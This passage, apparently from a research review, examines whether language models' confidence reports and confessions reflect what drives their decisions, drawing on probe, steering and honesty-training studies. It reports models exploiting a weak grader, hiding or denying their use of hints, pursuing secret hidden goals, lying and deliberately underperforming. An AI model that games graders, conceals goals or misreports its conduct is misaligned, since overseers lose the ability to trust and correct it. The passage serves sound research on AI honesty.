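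To test for a causal effect, the researcher compared the model's activity after answers with high and low verbal confidence, then did the same for log-probability confidence. The two resulting directions partly overlapped, and subtracting the overlap left a component specific to verbal confidence. Unlike the direction in the earlier Gemma experiment, this component came entirely from activity before the model could abstain, so the researcher did not use the probability of abstaining to choose the examples.

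Adding the low-confidence version while the model decided whether to answer made it abstain more often on 200 other questions. The high-confidence version had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, probably because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The component specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both signals.

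The result is further evidence that reports and decisions share a cause, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The researcher did not run the test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate. The experiment also does not show whether the shared signal is a belief about the answer or a readiness to commit to it, because steering either one could change abstention.

### What training for correctness might move

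Neither study gave the models further confidence training, so we can only infer how it would affect the link between reports and decisions. If untrained reports follow the model's readiness to commit, rewarding accurate reports would put pressure on what they express to change. Training could change the internal state that reports and decisions share, which would improve decisions too. Or it could change only the reports, perhaps by making them draw more on the evidence in the log-probabilities, which would weaken their existing link to decisions.

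*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) provides some evidence about what trained confidence reports draw on. The study trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the models' true accuracy. In other domains, it followed how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option, whether or not that option was right. The second pattern appeared earlier in training and carried over to new datasets.

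Outside the training data, the reports therefore seem to have been based on something close to log-probability confidence. That signal also helps to predict abstention, so such training might preserve part of the link between reports and decisions. But Yax and colleagues' finding is about what the reports track, and a model could learn to report this signal without changing how it decides.

Checking whether the trained report still predicts abstention would not distinguish the two possibilities. In GPT-4o, log-probability confidence predicted whether the model would answer or abstain better than its verbal rating did (AUROC 0.85 compared with 0.71). If training only taught GPT-4o to report its log-probability confidence, its reports would predict its decisions better even if no decision changed. In Gemma 4, the same change would make the reports predict decisions less well, with the AUROC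 falling from 0.80 to 0.64.

A better measurement is whether the model's decisions become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 84.6% of its wrong answers and 65.1% of its right ones. To compare such decisions before and after training the report, researchers should rank the answers by the model's probability of abstaining, so that a general increase in caution does not look like an improvement. If the AUROC of this ranking for correctness rises, the training has affected the decisions. If the reports become more accurate but the ranking does not change, the training has probably changed only the reports.

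Steering would provide a second check. Before training, researchers would find a direction that changes both the reported confidence and the decision to abstain. After training, they would apply it again. If it still changed abstention but not the report, training would have disconnected the report from a signal that the decision still uses. If it changed neither, the model might now represent that signal differently, and researchers would have to find the direction again before drawing a conclusion.

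## What probes of internal activity show about confidence reports

A probe reads a model's internal activity but, unlike steering, doesn't change it. Researchers use probes to check whether a model has information about its own accuracy that its confidence reports leave out.

### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. To train a probe, researchers collect these lists for many questions, together with the quantity they want to predict, such as how often the model answers each question correctly. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum:

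estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The h values are the model's activity, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction, and activity further along it gives a higher estimate. The researchers test the formula on questions they left out of the fitting.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect that a directory has a French name from the coding agent's activity, even if the name has no effect on whether the agent deletes the directory.

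A probe can also succeed by picking up shallow features of the text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) checks for this with a predictor that uses only the wording and length of the question and answer. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.56 for whether the model would change its answer, where 0.5 is chance, so such features can't explain the performance of a probe that does much better.

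### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7–8 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer questions without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe to predict what share of 50 attempts would be right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

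A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a number. The directions of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer (0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for an accurate report but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

They also computed a confidence direction by subtracting average activity on low-confidence cases from average activity on high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to state its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem.

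They call this "reasoning contamination", but the timing makes that explanation doubtful. They recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt asked for the confidence before the solution. The reversal therefore reflects how the model processed the request rather than interference from reasoning it had already written.

### Whether a right angle means separate mechanisms

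Two probes can point at right angles (a cosine of zero) and still give similar readings. For example, if one probe reads only h₁ and the other reads only h₂, their readings will rise and fall together if h₁ and h₂ do so across questions.

Miao and Ungar tested for this by finding ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the leading directions was 0.40, and it was lower in most layers. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. In this model, the two kinds of information seem mostly separate.

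However, this partly restates the fact that the model's reports were poor. If a probe predicts stated confidence well, its readings must be about as weakly related to accuracy as the stated numbers are. The more informative result is that a signal for accuracy was available at all.

The geometry also doesn't show how the model calculates its report. A later layer can read a signal from one direction and write its result in another, so a report could depend on the accuracy signal and still have its own direction. Two tests that change the activity are more relevant, though neither is conclusive.

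Pushing activity along the confidence direction changed the confidence the models reported. Mistral-7B's average confidence on mathematics went from 23% with the strongest downward push to 99% with the strongest upward one. When the model also had to solve the problem, stronger pushes made its answers less accurate, which suggests that the direction also affects problem-solving. But the largest pushes were 75% of the activity's usual size, compared with at most 6% in the Gemma abstention experiment, and pushes that large could disrupt many processes at once.

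Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set how strongly to steer the model on each question, so that it would state the probe's estimate. ECE on mathematics fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The model solved each problem and stated its confidence in separate runs, so by design the steering made its reports more accurate without changing its answers or anything else it did.

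### What forecasting models leave out of their reports

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast real events. The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities (expected calibration error of 0.044 versus 0.093), but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.756 versus 0.758).

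The probe's advantage on this test therefore came from correcting the model's overconfidence. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44%. Anyone with a record of past results could correct the stated numbers in the same way, and the probe had learned from such a record. Its advantage is weak evidence that the model's internal activity contained information missing from its stated confidence.

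The evidence is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the stated probabilities. The probe still did better after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already revealed a probability in its reasoning. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a model with Ma and colleagues' separate-credit method. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best other measure, which was based on log-probabilities. Even after confidence training, the model's activity contained information about correctness that its reports lacked. After recalibration, though, the stated numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

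Another experiment removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. The written reasoning did not change measurably in 107 of those cases, but the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of them. The stated probability seems to have reflected the model's internal processing better than the written reasoning did.

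A larger version of the forecaster stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it skip its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. Much of its stated confidence was therefore settled before it began to reason. None of these experiments asked the model to make a decision using its forecast, so they can't show whether its decisions would match its stated confidence or the probe's reading.

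### Reports that vary too little

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence in 30 models with log-probabilities, a simpler measure of internal confidence than probes. On eight classification tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. The correlation rose to 0.48 when confidence was averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, but an agent has to decide about individual cases.

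The two measures can correlate weakly even if they have the same source. For example, if a model states 9 or 10 out of 10 for almost everything, its reports can't reflect differences between questions. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the pattern depended on how widely the stated numbers were spread, and they describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". They also warn that log-probabilities are not the true uncertainty, so a report that agrees with them could still be wrong.

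A confidence report can also fail to depend on the answer it describes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) sampled up to 30 answers to each question, showed a model each one in turn, and compared the confidence levels it was likely to state. The levels were often almost the same. At the extreme, a model that states 90% for any answer it sees would give "safe" and "unsafe" a total of 180%. The 90% may describe how familiar the question seems, but it can't be a belief about the option the model chose.

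Some of the sampled answers may have differed only in wording, in which case similar confidence would be appropriate. But the untrained reports were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, and rewarded a large gap in confidence between them. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC on trivia from 0.56 to 0.77. ConfTuner reached only 0.66 but had a lower calibration error (ECE). For Gemma 2, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC (0.83 compared with 0.77). A confidence report that depends on the answer is closer to a belief that could guide a choice between answers, but the training does not make the model use the report to choose.

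### Inside a model before and after confidence training

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares Llama-3-8B's internal activity before and after training with the RLCR reward. The training cut the model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

Training changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the digits of the confidence score. The probabilities hardly changed for the label before the score or for a typical word of the reasoning.

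They also compared the overall geometry of the activity at the score, using a measure that equals 1 when two sets of activity have the same structure. The measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they translated each layer's activity into the number it would produce, the main difference appeared in the late layers, where most wrong answers ended with high confidence before training and many ended with low confidence afterwards.

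Another copy of the model learned to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. This changed the geometry of the late layers much more than confidence training did, although the weights changed by a similar amount. Confidence training therefore seems to need less internal reorganisation than teaching a model to flag doubts as it works.

The geometry could look nearly unchanged despite a small change in a direction that matters for decisions, because the measure summarises all the activity at once. The researchers also took the measure at the confidence score, but a decision about whether to delete a directory would happen elsewhere.

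Studies give conflicting evidence about where in a response a model forms its trained confidence report. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, replacing the model's internal activity at the confidence digits had almost no effect, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. This suggests that the model forms its confidence over the whole response. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, replacing activity at the confidence position changed the report and left 83% of answers unchanged. The two studies used different training and replacement methods, so each result could be correct for the models it tested.

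### Access to a signal, or a new translation step

These results may mean that confidence training lets the model's reports use a signal the model already had. They may also mean that training adds a step that translates the signal into a number, and the model's decisions need not use that step. Both could be true, because the new step could translate the existing signal. For the coding agent, the important question is whether the decision to delete also depends on that signal.

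Some evidence suggests that models' decisions use an internal confidence signal. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The researchers compared the model's choices with how widely its probabilities were spread over the possible answers. After they accounted for surface cues, the choices usually followed this spread more closely than the model's stated confidence did.

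*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to choose between answering and delegating also improved its stated confidence, although the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate". A signal shared by decisions and reports would explain this. However, the training was on decisions and the improvement carried over to reports, while confidence training would need improvements in reports to carry over to decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between stated confidence and choosing between two questions.

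The small changes inside the trained Llama model are consistent with both interpretations, because activity recorded where the model gives its confidence score doesn't show which signal the model uses to make decisions.

### Training reports to match an internal signal

Some researchers train confidence reports to match a signal from the model itself, instead of scoring them only on whether each answer was right. Whether this brings the reports closer to what drives the model's actions depends on the signal.

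*Making LLMs Say What They Know* uses a probe's estimate of correctness as the training target for stated confidence. Before training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.76–0.88 in seven of eight models, while the models' stated confidence was nearly always 95% or more. After training, the stated confidence of models with 7–32 billion parameters recovered 91–115% of the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A figure above 100% means the report did better than the probe. The target comes from internal activity, but the probe learned from known answers, so the method still teaches the model to predict correctness.

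Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that the share of sampled answers that are right is a poor guide to a model's internal confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times seems surer than one that gives ten different wrong answers, yet both score zero. Their method, CogAlign, sets the target as follows, where s is the share of right answers, a is the share of refusals, and H measures how varied the errors are, from 0 to 1:

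- If no answer is right, the target is 0.25(1 − a)(1 − H).
- If some are right, the target is s + 0.25(1 − s)H.

Ten identical wrong answers give a target of 25%, and ten different ones give 0%. With seven right answers and three identical wrong ones, the target is 70%. It rises to about 74% if the three wrong answers all differ, because no single wrong answer is then common compared with the right one. Across six datasets, training towards this target cut average ECE from 25.4% to 6.4% and raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67.

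The target is the same for every answer to a given question, so a model that follows it exactly would state 70% whether its answer is right or wrong. Seo and colleagues tried to remove this fault.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating confidence that matches how consistently it repeats a claim. If nine out of ten sampled responses agree with a sentence, the faithful confidence is 90%, even if the sentence is false. The reward also has parts for correctness and ordinary calibration.

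The model also predicts how faithful its own confidence numbers are. Training gives extra weight to responses that are more faithful than average, and this weight grows as the model's predictions improve. On a scale where 1 means that reports match consistency perfectly, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83, but fell to 0.51 under the same training without the extra weight. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with the extra weight and to 0.77 without it.

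Training on self-consistency can also go wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the planned version of this training failed on Gemma 3 4B because a filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. A revised version raised AUROC on an unfamiliar test from 0.54 to 0.62, but the model then stated only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points.

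### Whether the target is what drives action

The targets differ most on confident mistakes. The table shows each target's value for a question to which a model always gives the same wrong answer.

| Target | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers that are right (Jang and colleagues) | 0% |
| CogAlign (Li, He and colleagues) | 25% |
| Agreement among sampled answers (Liu and colleagues) | 100% |
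| Probe's estimate of correctness (*Making LLMs Say What They Know*) | Depends on whether the model's activity reveals the mistake |

When an agent's answer is wrong, a supervisor who wants to prevent the mistake would prefer a low confidence report, but a high one may better predict what the agent will do if it acts on its answer without hesitation. In such cases, the report can't match both the answer's accuracy and the agent's behavior unless training also changes the behavior.

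Agreement among samples is not a direct measure of the belief behind an action either. A model may give the same best guess every time and still decline to act on it when a mistake would have serious consequences. Agreement can also change a lot with the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's outputs are, so it is hard to treat as a fixed belief. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature, their forecaster's agreement with itself fell from 66% to 30%, while its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%.

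A correctness signal may also explain decisions less well than the untrained report does. In the follow-up experiment on commitment and abstention, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used stated and log-probability confidence together to predict what each model would do. Of the variation in abstention that these measures explained, a median of 34% was unique to the stronger of two verbal measures, 11% was unique to log-probabilities, and 45% was shared by more than one measure. For correctness, 42–87% of the explained variation was unique to log-probabilities.

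Training reports to track correctness could therefore weaken their link to decisions, and the practical tests of trained confidence don't check for this. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a rule outside the model uses the confidence score to determine when to look up more information.

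## What happens when models are trained to report on their own conduct

Developers also train models to report on what they have done, such as whether they followed instructions or cheated on a test. They often reward this report separately from the answer, as in some kinds of confidence training. Either kind of report may draw on information the model has about its own behaviour, or only on clues that usually accompany that behaviour. Reports on conduct are easier to study than confidence reports, because researchers can usually find out what the model did.

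### What untrained explanations leave out

Models often explain an answer without mentioning what produced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for example by putting the right answer to every worked example in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) did not mention the bias.

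In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

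Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models and found much more variation. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. The measured rates also depend on the classification method, since three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though they may omit it only because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

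If a model doesn't mention a hint it was given, that doesn't prove its explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and a model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning.

The information does seem to be available inside the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who applied probes before the model had written anything. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a second model that read the full reasoning.

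A model's explanation can also misdescribe how it did a calculation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

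The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing made its explanations match the method it used. This is a single example, and a model can report its confidence accurately without knowing how it calculates anything. But the example shows that a model can learn to do something and learn to describe it through separate processes.

### Rewarding a confession separately

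To encourage accurate reporting, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-5-Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met them, and notes any uncertainties. A second model grades the confession for accuracy. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the reward for honesty does not depend on performance on the task.

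Suppose a model earns 1 point by exploiting a flaw in the task's grader and an average of 0.5 by attempting the task honestly. An accurate confession earns it 1 more point.

| What the model does | Task reward | Confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the flaw and confesses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it accurately | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Exploits the flaw and denies it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

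If the developer instead took away the task point whenever the model admitted an exploit, the model would get 1 point for confessing and 2 for a denial that fooled the second model. Keeping the rewards separate removes this incentive to lie, but the model still has an incentive to exploit the flaw.

Something close to this happened in one of OpenAI's experiments. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each line, and a weak grader checked the result. During training, the model learned to trick the grader into accepting lines of the wrong length. On responses with wrong word counts, the grader's accuracy started at around 50% and then fell, while the model's rate of confessing to the error rose to 100%.

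The confessions therefore became more accurate while the conduct they described got worse. This helps a supervisor who reads the confessions, but it does not show that they drew on whatever led the model to cheat, because the model could have written them by counting the words in its finished answer, as any reader could.

The researchers also tested confessions in situations unlike those in training, where models sometimes cheat, make up facts or deliberately underperform. They measured how often the model admitted the specific misbehaviour when it had occurred. The model already did so fairly often before confession training, and the training raised the rate slightly.

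### Admissions that match belief or truth

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 factual questions. In half of the conversations, the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training covered both the initial answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

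The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one, it had to book flights for visitors, and its hidden goal was to use only American Airlines, even though others were far cheaper. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal. The trained version almost always did, and it made false admissions at most 1% of the time.

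The model admitted to having the hidden goal whether or not it had achieved it, which it did in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. When asked about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, the trained model detected hidden goals almost as well as it did in its own transcripts, although it recovered fewer details. Much of the skill therefore seems to be a willingness to disclose what is in the text.

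Some of this willingness may come from weaker obedience. When a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on confidence. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They treated that answer as the model's belief, and trained two versions:

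- One learned to call the true answer true and its own wrong answer false.
- The other learned to call its own wrong answer true and the true answer false.

The first version's admissions matched the facts, but little of its honesty carried over to hidden goals. Much more carried over in the second version, whose admissions matched its beliefs, though less than in the version trained on ordinary questions.

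Confidence training creates the same conflict when a model is confidently wrong, because it rewards the model for reporting low confidence in an answer it believes. If confidence reports work like these admissions, such examples could teach a model to predict whether its answers are correct without teaching it to report what it believes. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whether training the report changes the conduct

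The training by Li and colleagues left the model about as likely as before to achieve its hidden goals. *Split Personality Training* deliberately creates a similar separation between reporting and behavior. It puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switches the adapter off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the main model behaves.

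Most report training changes weights that the model also uses to act, so it can change the model's actions too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained on contrasting sets of first-person replies. The choice of set affected how often models stopped after hearing that they were wrong, in the same direction in all three model families. The training also changed how much most of the models claimed for themselves in negotiations.

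These replies expressed general attitudes, while a confidence score is only a number or a few words, so training on it may affect conduct less. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that what a model learns to say about itself won't affect what it does.

### General honesty or a reserved channel

Rowan Wang, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic (2025) compared two ways to get honest reports. One was to train the model to answer honestly when asked about its earlier replies. Across five settings outside the training data, this training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Three of the five settings used models that the researchers had trained to lie about particular facts, and the honesty training did not mention those facts.

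The other method reserved a marked block of the output for honest statements and never rewarded dishonesty there. The researchers hoped the model would not carry its usual habits into the block. They tried giving the block its own writing style. They also trained the model to lie in ordinary replies while answering the same questions honestly in the block. None of these versions did better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the block only at test time. The model often told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

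A confidence field is also a reserved part of the output. These failures suggest that a special format and a separate reward are not enough to isolate a report from the rest of the model. That could help or hurt, because both honest and dishonest habits can carry over.

Marks then publicly questioned what OpenAI's confession training had achieved, and two OpenAI researchers, Gabe Wu and Boaz Barak, replied. Marks argued that honesty training works only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. GPT-4.1 could already judge 99% of the factual answers correctly when asked if they were true. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit mistakes they had written for it, most of the benefit disappeared.

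OpenAI's training data may have contained few dishonest confessions to correct. Barak agreed that the researchers had chosen their tests to produce bad behaviour, not dishonest confessions, and that the model confessed well without training. Wu reported that the researchers had looked for deliberate omissions before training and found none. They found none after training either, so the improvement on those tests can't have come from fewer deliberate omissions.

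Marks at first suspected that the model had only learned what its grader rewarded, but he dropped this idea after Wu pointed out that the tests used different situations and a different grading question. Marks now thinks the model probably became more thorough. Wu agreed that this was possible but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest. Wu noted that on some tests the model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done, which could happen if its confessions became longer and more inclusive.

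They also disagreed about the word-count experiment. Wu saw it as a realistic case in which ordinary training makes answers dishonest while confession training keeps confessions accurate. Marks expected that, without confession training, confessions would not have got worse and might have improved, because a model that learns to exploit a grader may also get better at recognising exploits. The OpenAI side expected no such improvement. The researchers had not trained a version without confessions, so the experiment can't show which view is right.

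Barak and Marks both still think a channel reserved for honest reports could work. Barak wants to test the idea with much more training. Marks thinks making it work will be harder than he first expected. He accepts that a model's ordinary habits seem to carry over into its written reasoning, which was his main example of a channel where reports stay honest.

Whether the gains come from honesty or thoroughness also matters for confidence reports. A model that checks its answer more carefully can write a better confession or give a better confidence estimate without access to the belief that guided its original action.

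### False confessions and uncertain beliefs

A later paper, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Marks, Nanda and co-authors, 2026), studied Chinese models that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. Fine-tuning on general honesty data was among the best methods for getting true answers, but no method removed all the false ones. The models were good at recognising their own false answers when asked to classify them, so they had information about the falsehoods that they did not use when answering.

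Results from models trained to lie are harder to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what a model believes, its false statement may be sincere. This could affect the three settings in the Anthropic study that used models trained to lie, although honesty training did make those models' answers more accurate.

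A model can also confess too readily. *Did you lie?* reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. A model could score well on a test that counts only missed confessions by admitting to everything, much as it could avoid overconfidence by always reporting low confidence.

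### When nothing rewards the admission

Training can also change a model's reports without rewarding them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with small models that sometimes admitted failing at arithmetic puzzles. They then trained the models with rewards only for solving the puzzles, and repeated the training many times.

| What differed between runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
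|---|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Random seed, 20 runs of OLMo-2-1B | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Rounding in the computer's arithmetic, 6 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19–85% | 33–46% |

Qwen's average rate of admitting failures changed little, from 67.7% before this training to 62.8% afterwards. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. Training for success did not consistently teach the model to hide its failures, but it did not keep the admission rate stable either.

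Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions of failure more common and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them any more consistent, while supplying the first words of a report had a larger effect. A model that did not report its mistake might therefore have detected it but failed to start the report, though the experiment can't establish this.

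These results also suggest that researchers would need to train several copies of a model to test the effects of confidence training. If one trained copy's reports match its decisions less well than before, chance differences between training runs could be the reason. Confidence training rewards the report, which should make the reported number more stable across runs. But it doesn't reward agreement between the number and later decisions, so that agreement could vary as widely as these admissions did.

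Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This lowered the small models' success rate but slightly raised a larger model's.

### Whether the report follows the state it describes

A report can be accurate about an internal state without depending on it. Suppose a model has a neuron that is active when the text is in French, and the model is trained to report the neuron's activity. It could base its report on the neuron itself or on the language of the text. Both methods work on ordinary text. If researchers set the neuron to a high value while the text is in English, only the first method gives the right report.

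In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of particular neurons and two other internal signals. Ordinary training produced accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers replaced a signal with another value, the reports often didn't change to match, a failure they call "causal bypass". For replaced signals in the late layers, the reports were no more accurate than chance unless the signal was at the end of the text.

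They largely fixed it by changing signals during training as well. The new training minimised

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on inserted values) + β × (drift from the original model).

The weight w balances the two kinds of error, and β limits how far the model's ordinary predictions change. Reports now followed the inserted values much more closely and remained accurate on natural ones. They also generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training.

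When the researchers used the new weights only for the report, and switched them off while the model read the text, the reports stopped following inserted values even in the early layers. The model may have to change how it processes the text before it can report on some signals.

This experiment is the closest to the worry about confidence, because it shows that training can produce an accurate report that doesn't go through the thing it describes. The signals were much simpler than a belief, though, and for neurons, an added output layer produced the number rather than the model stating it in words. Researchers also know exactly which neuron the report should follow, but to train confidence the same way, they would first have to identify the internal signal that guides decisions.

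Models have some advantage in describing themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal processes did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same processes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this isn't evidence of introspection because it follows from the architecture: a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. For someone relying on a report, whether this counts as introspection matters less than whether the report changes when the internal state does, which a comparison between models can't show.

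### How confidence differs from a confession

A confession is usually about an act that someone can check. If the coding agent admits that it deleted a directory without looking for recent use, researchers can confirm this in its log. A claim that it was 60% sure the deletion was safe is harder to check, because no single outcome can prove it wrong. Researchers can test whether about 60 of 100 deletions reported with that confidence were safe, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent acted on the confidence it reported.

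Confidence reports are harder to train than confessions. A grader can compare a confession with a record of what the model did, but there is no such record of the belief behind a decision, so developers score confidence against outcomes instead.

Confessions and confidence reports also differ in timing. A confession comes after the act and can't guide it, so a confession to a bad deletion succeeds if it is truthful. An agent can state its confidence before it acts, when the report could still prevent the deletion. If the agent then ignores its own report, a supervisor can step in only if the report was accurate and someone was checking it.
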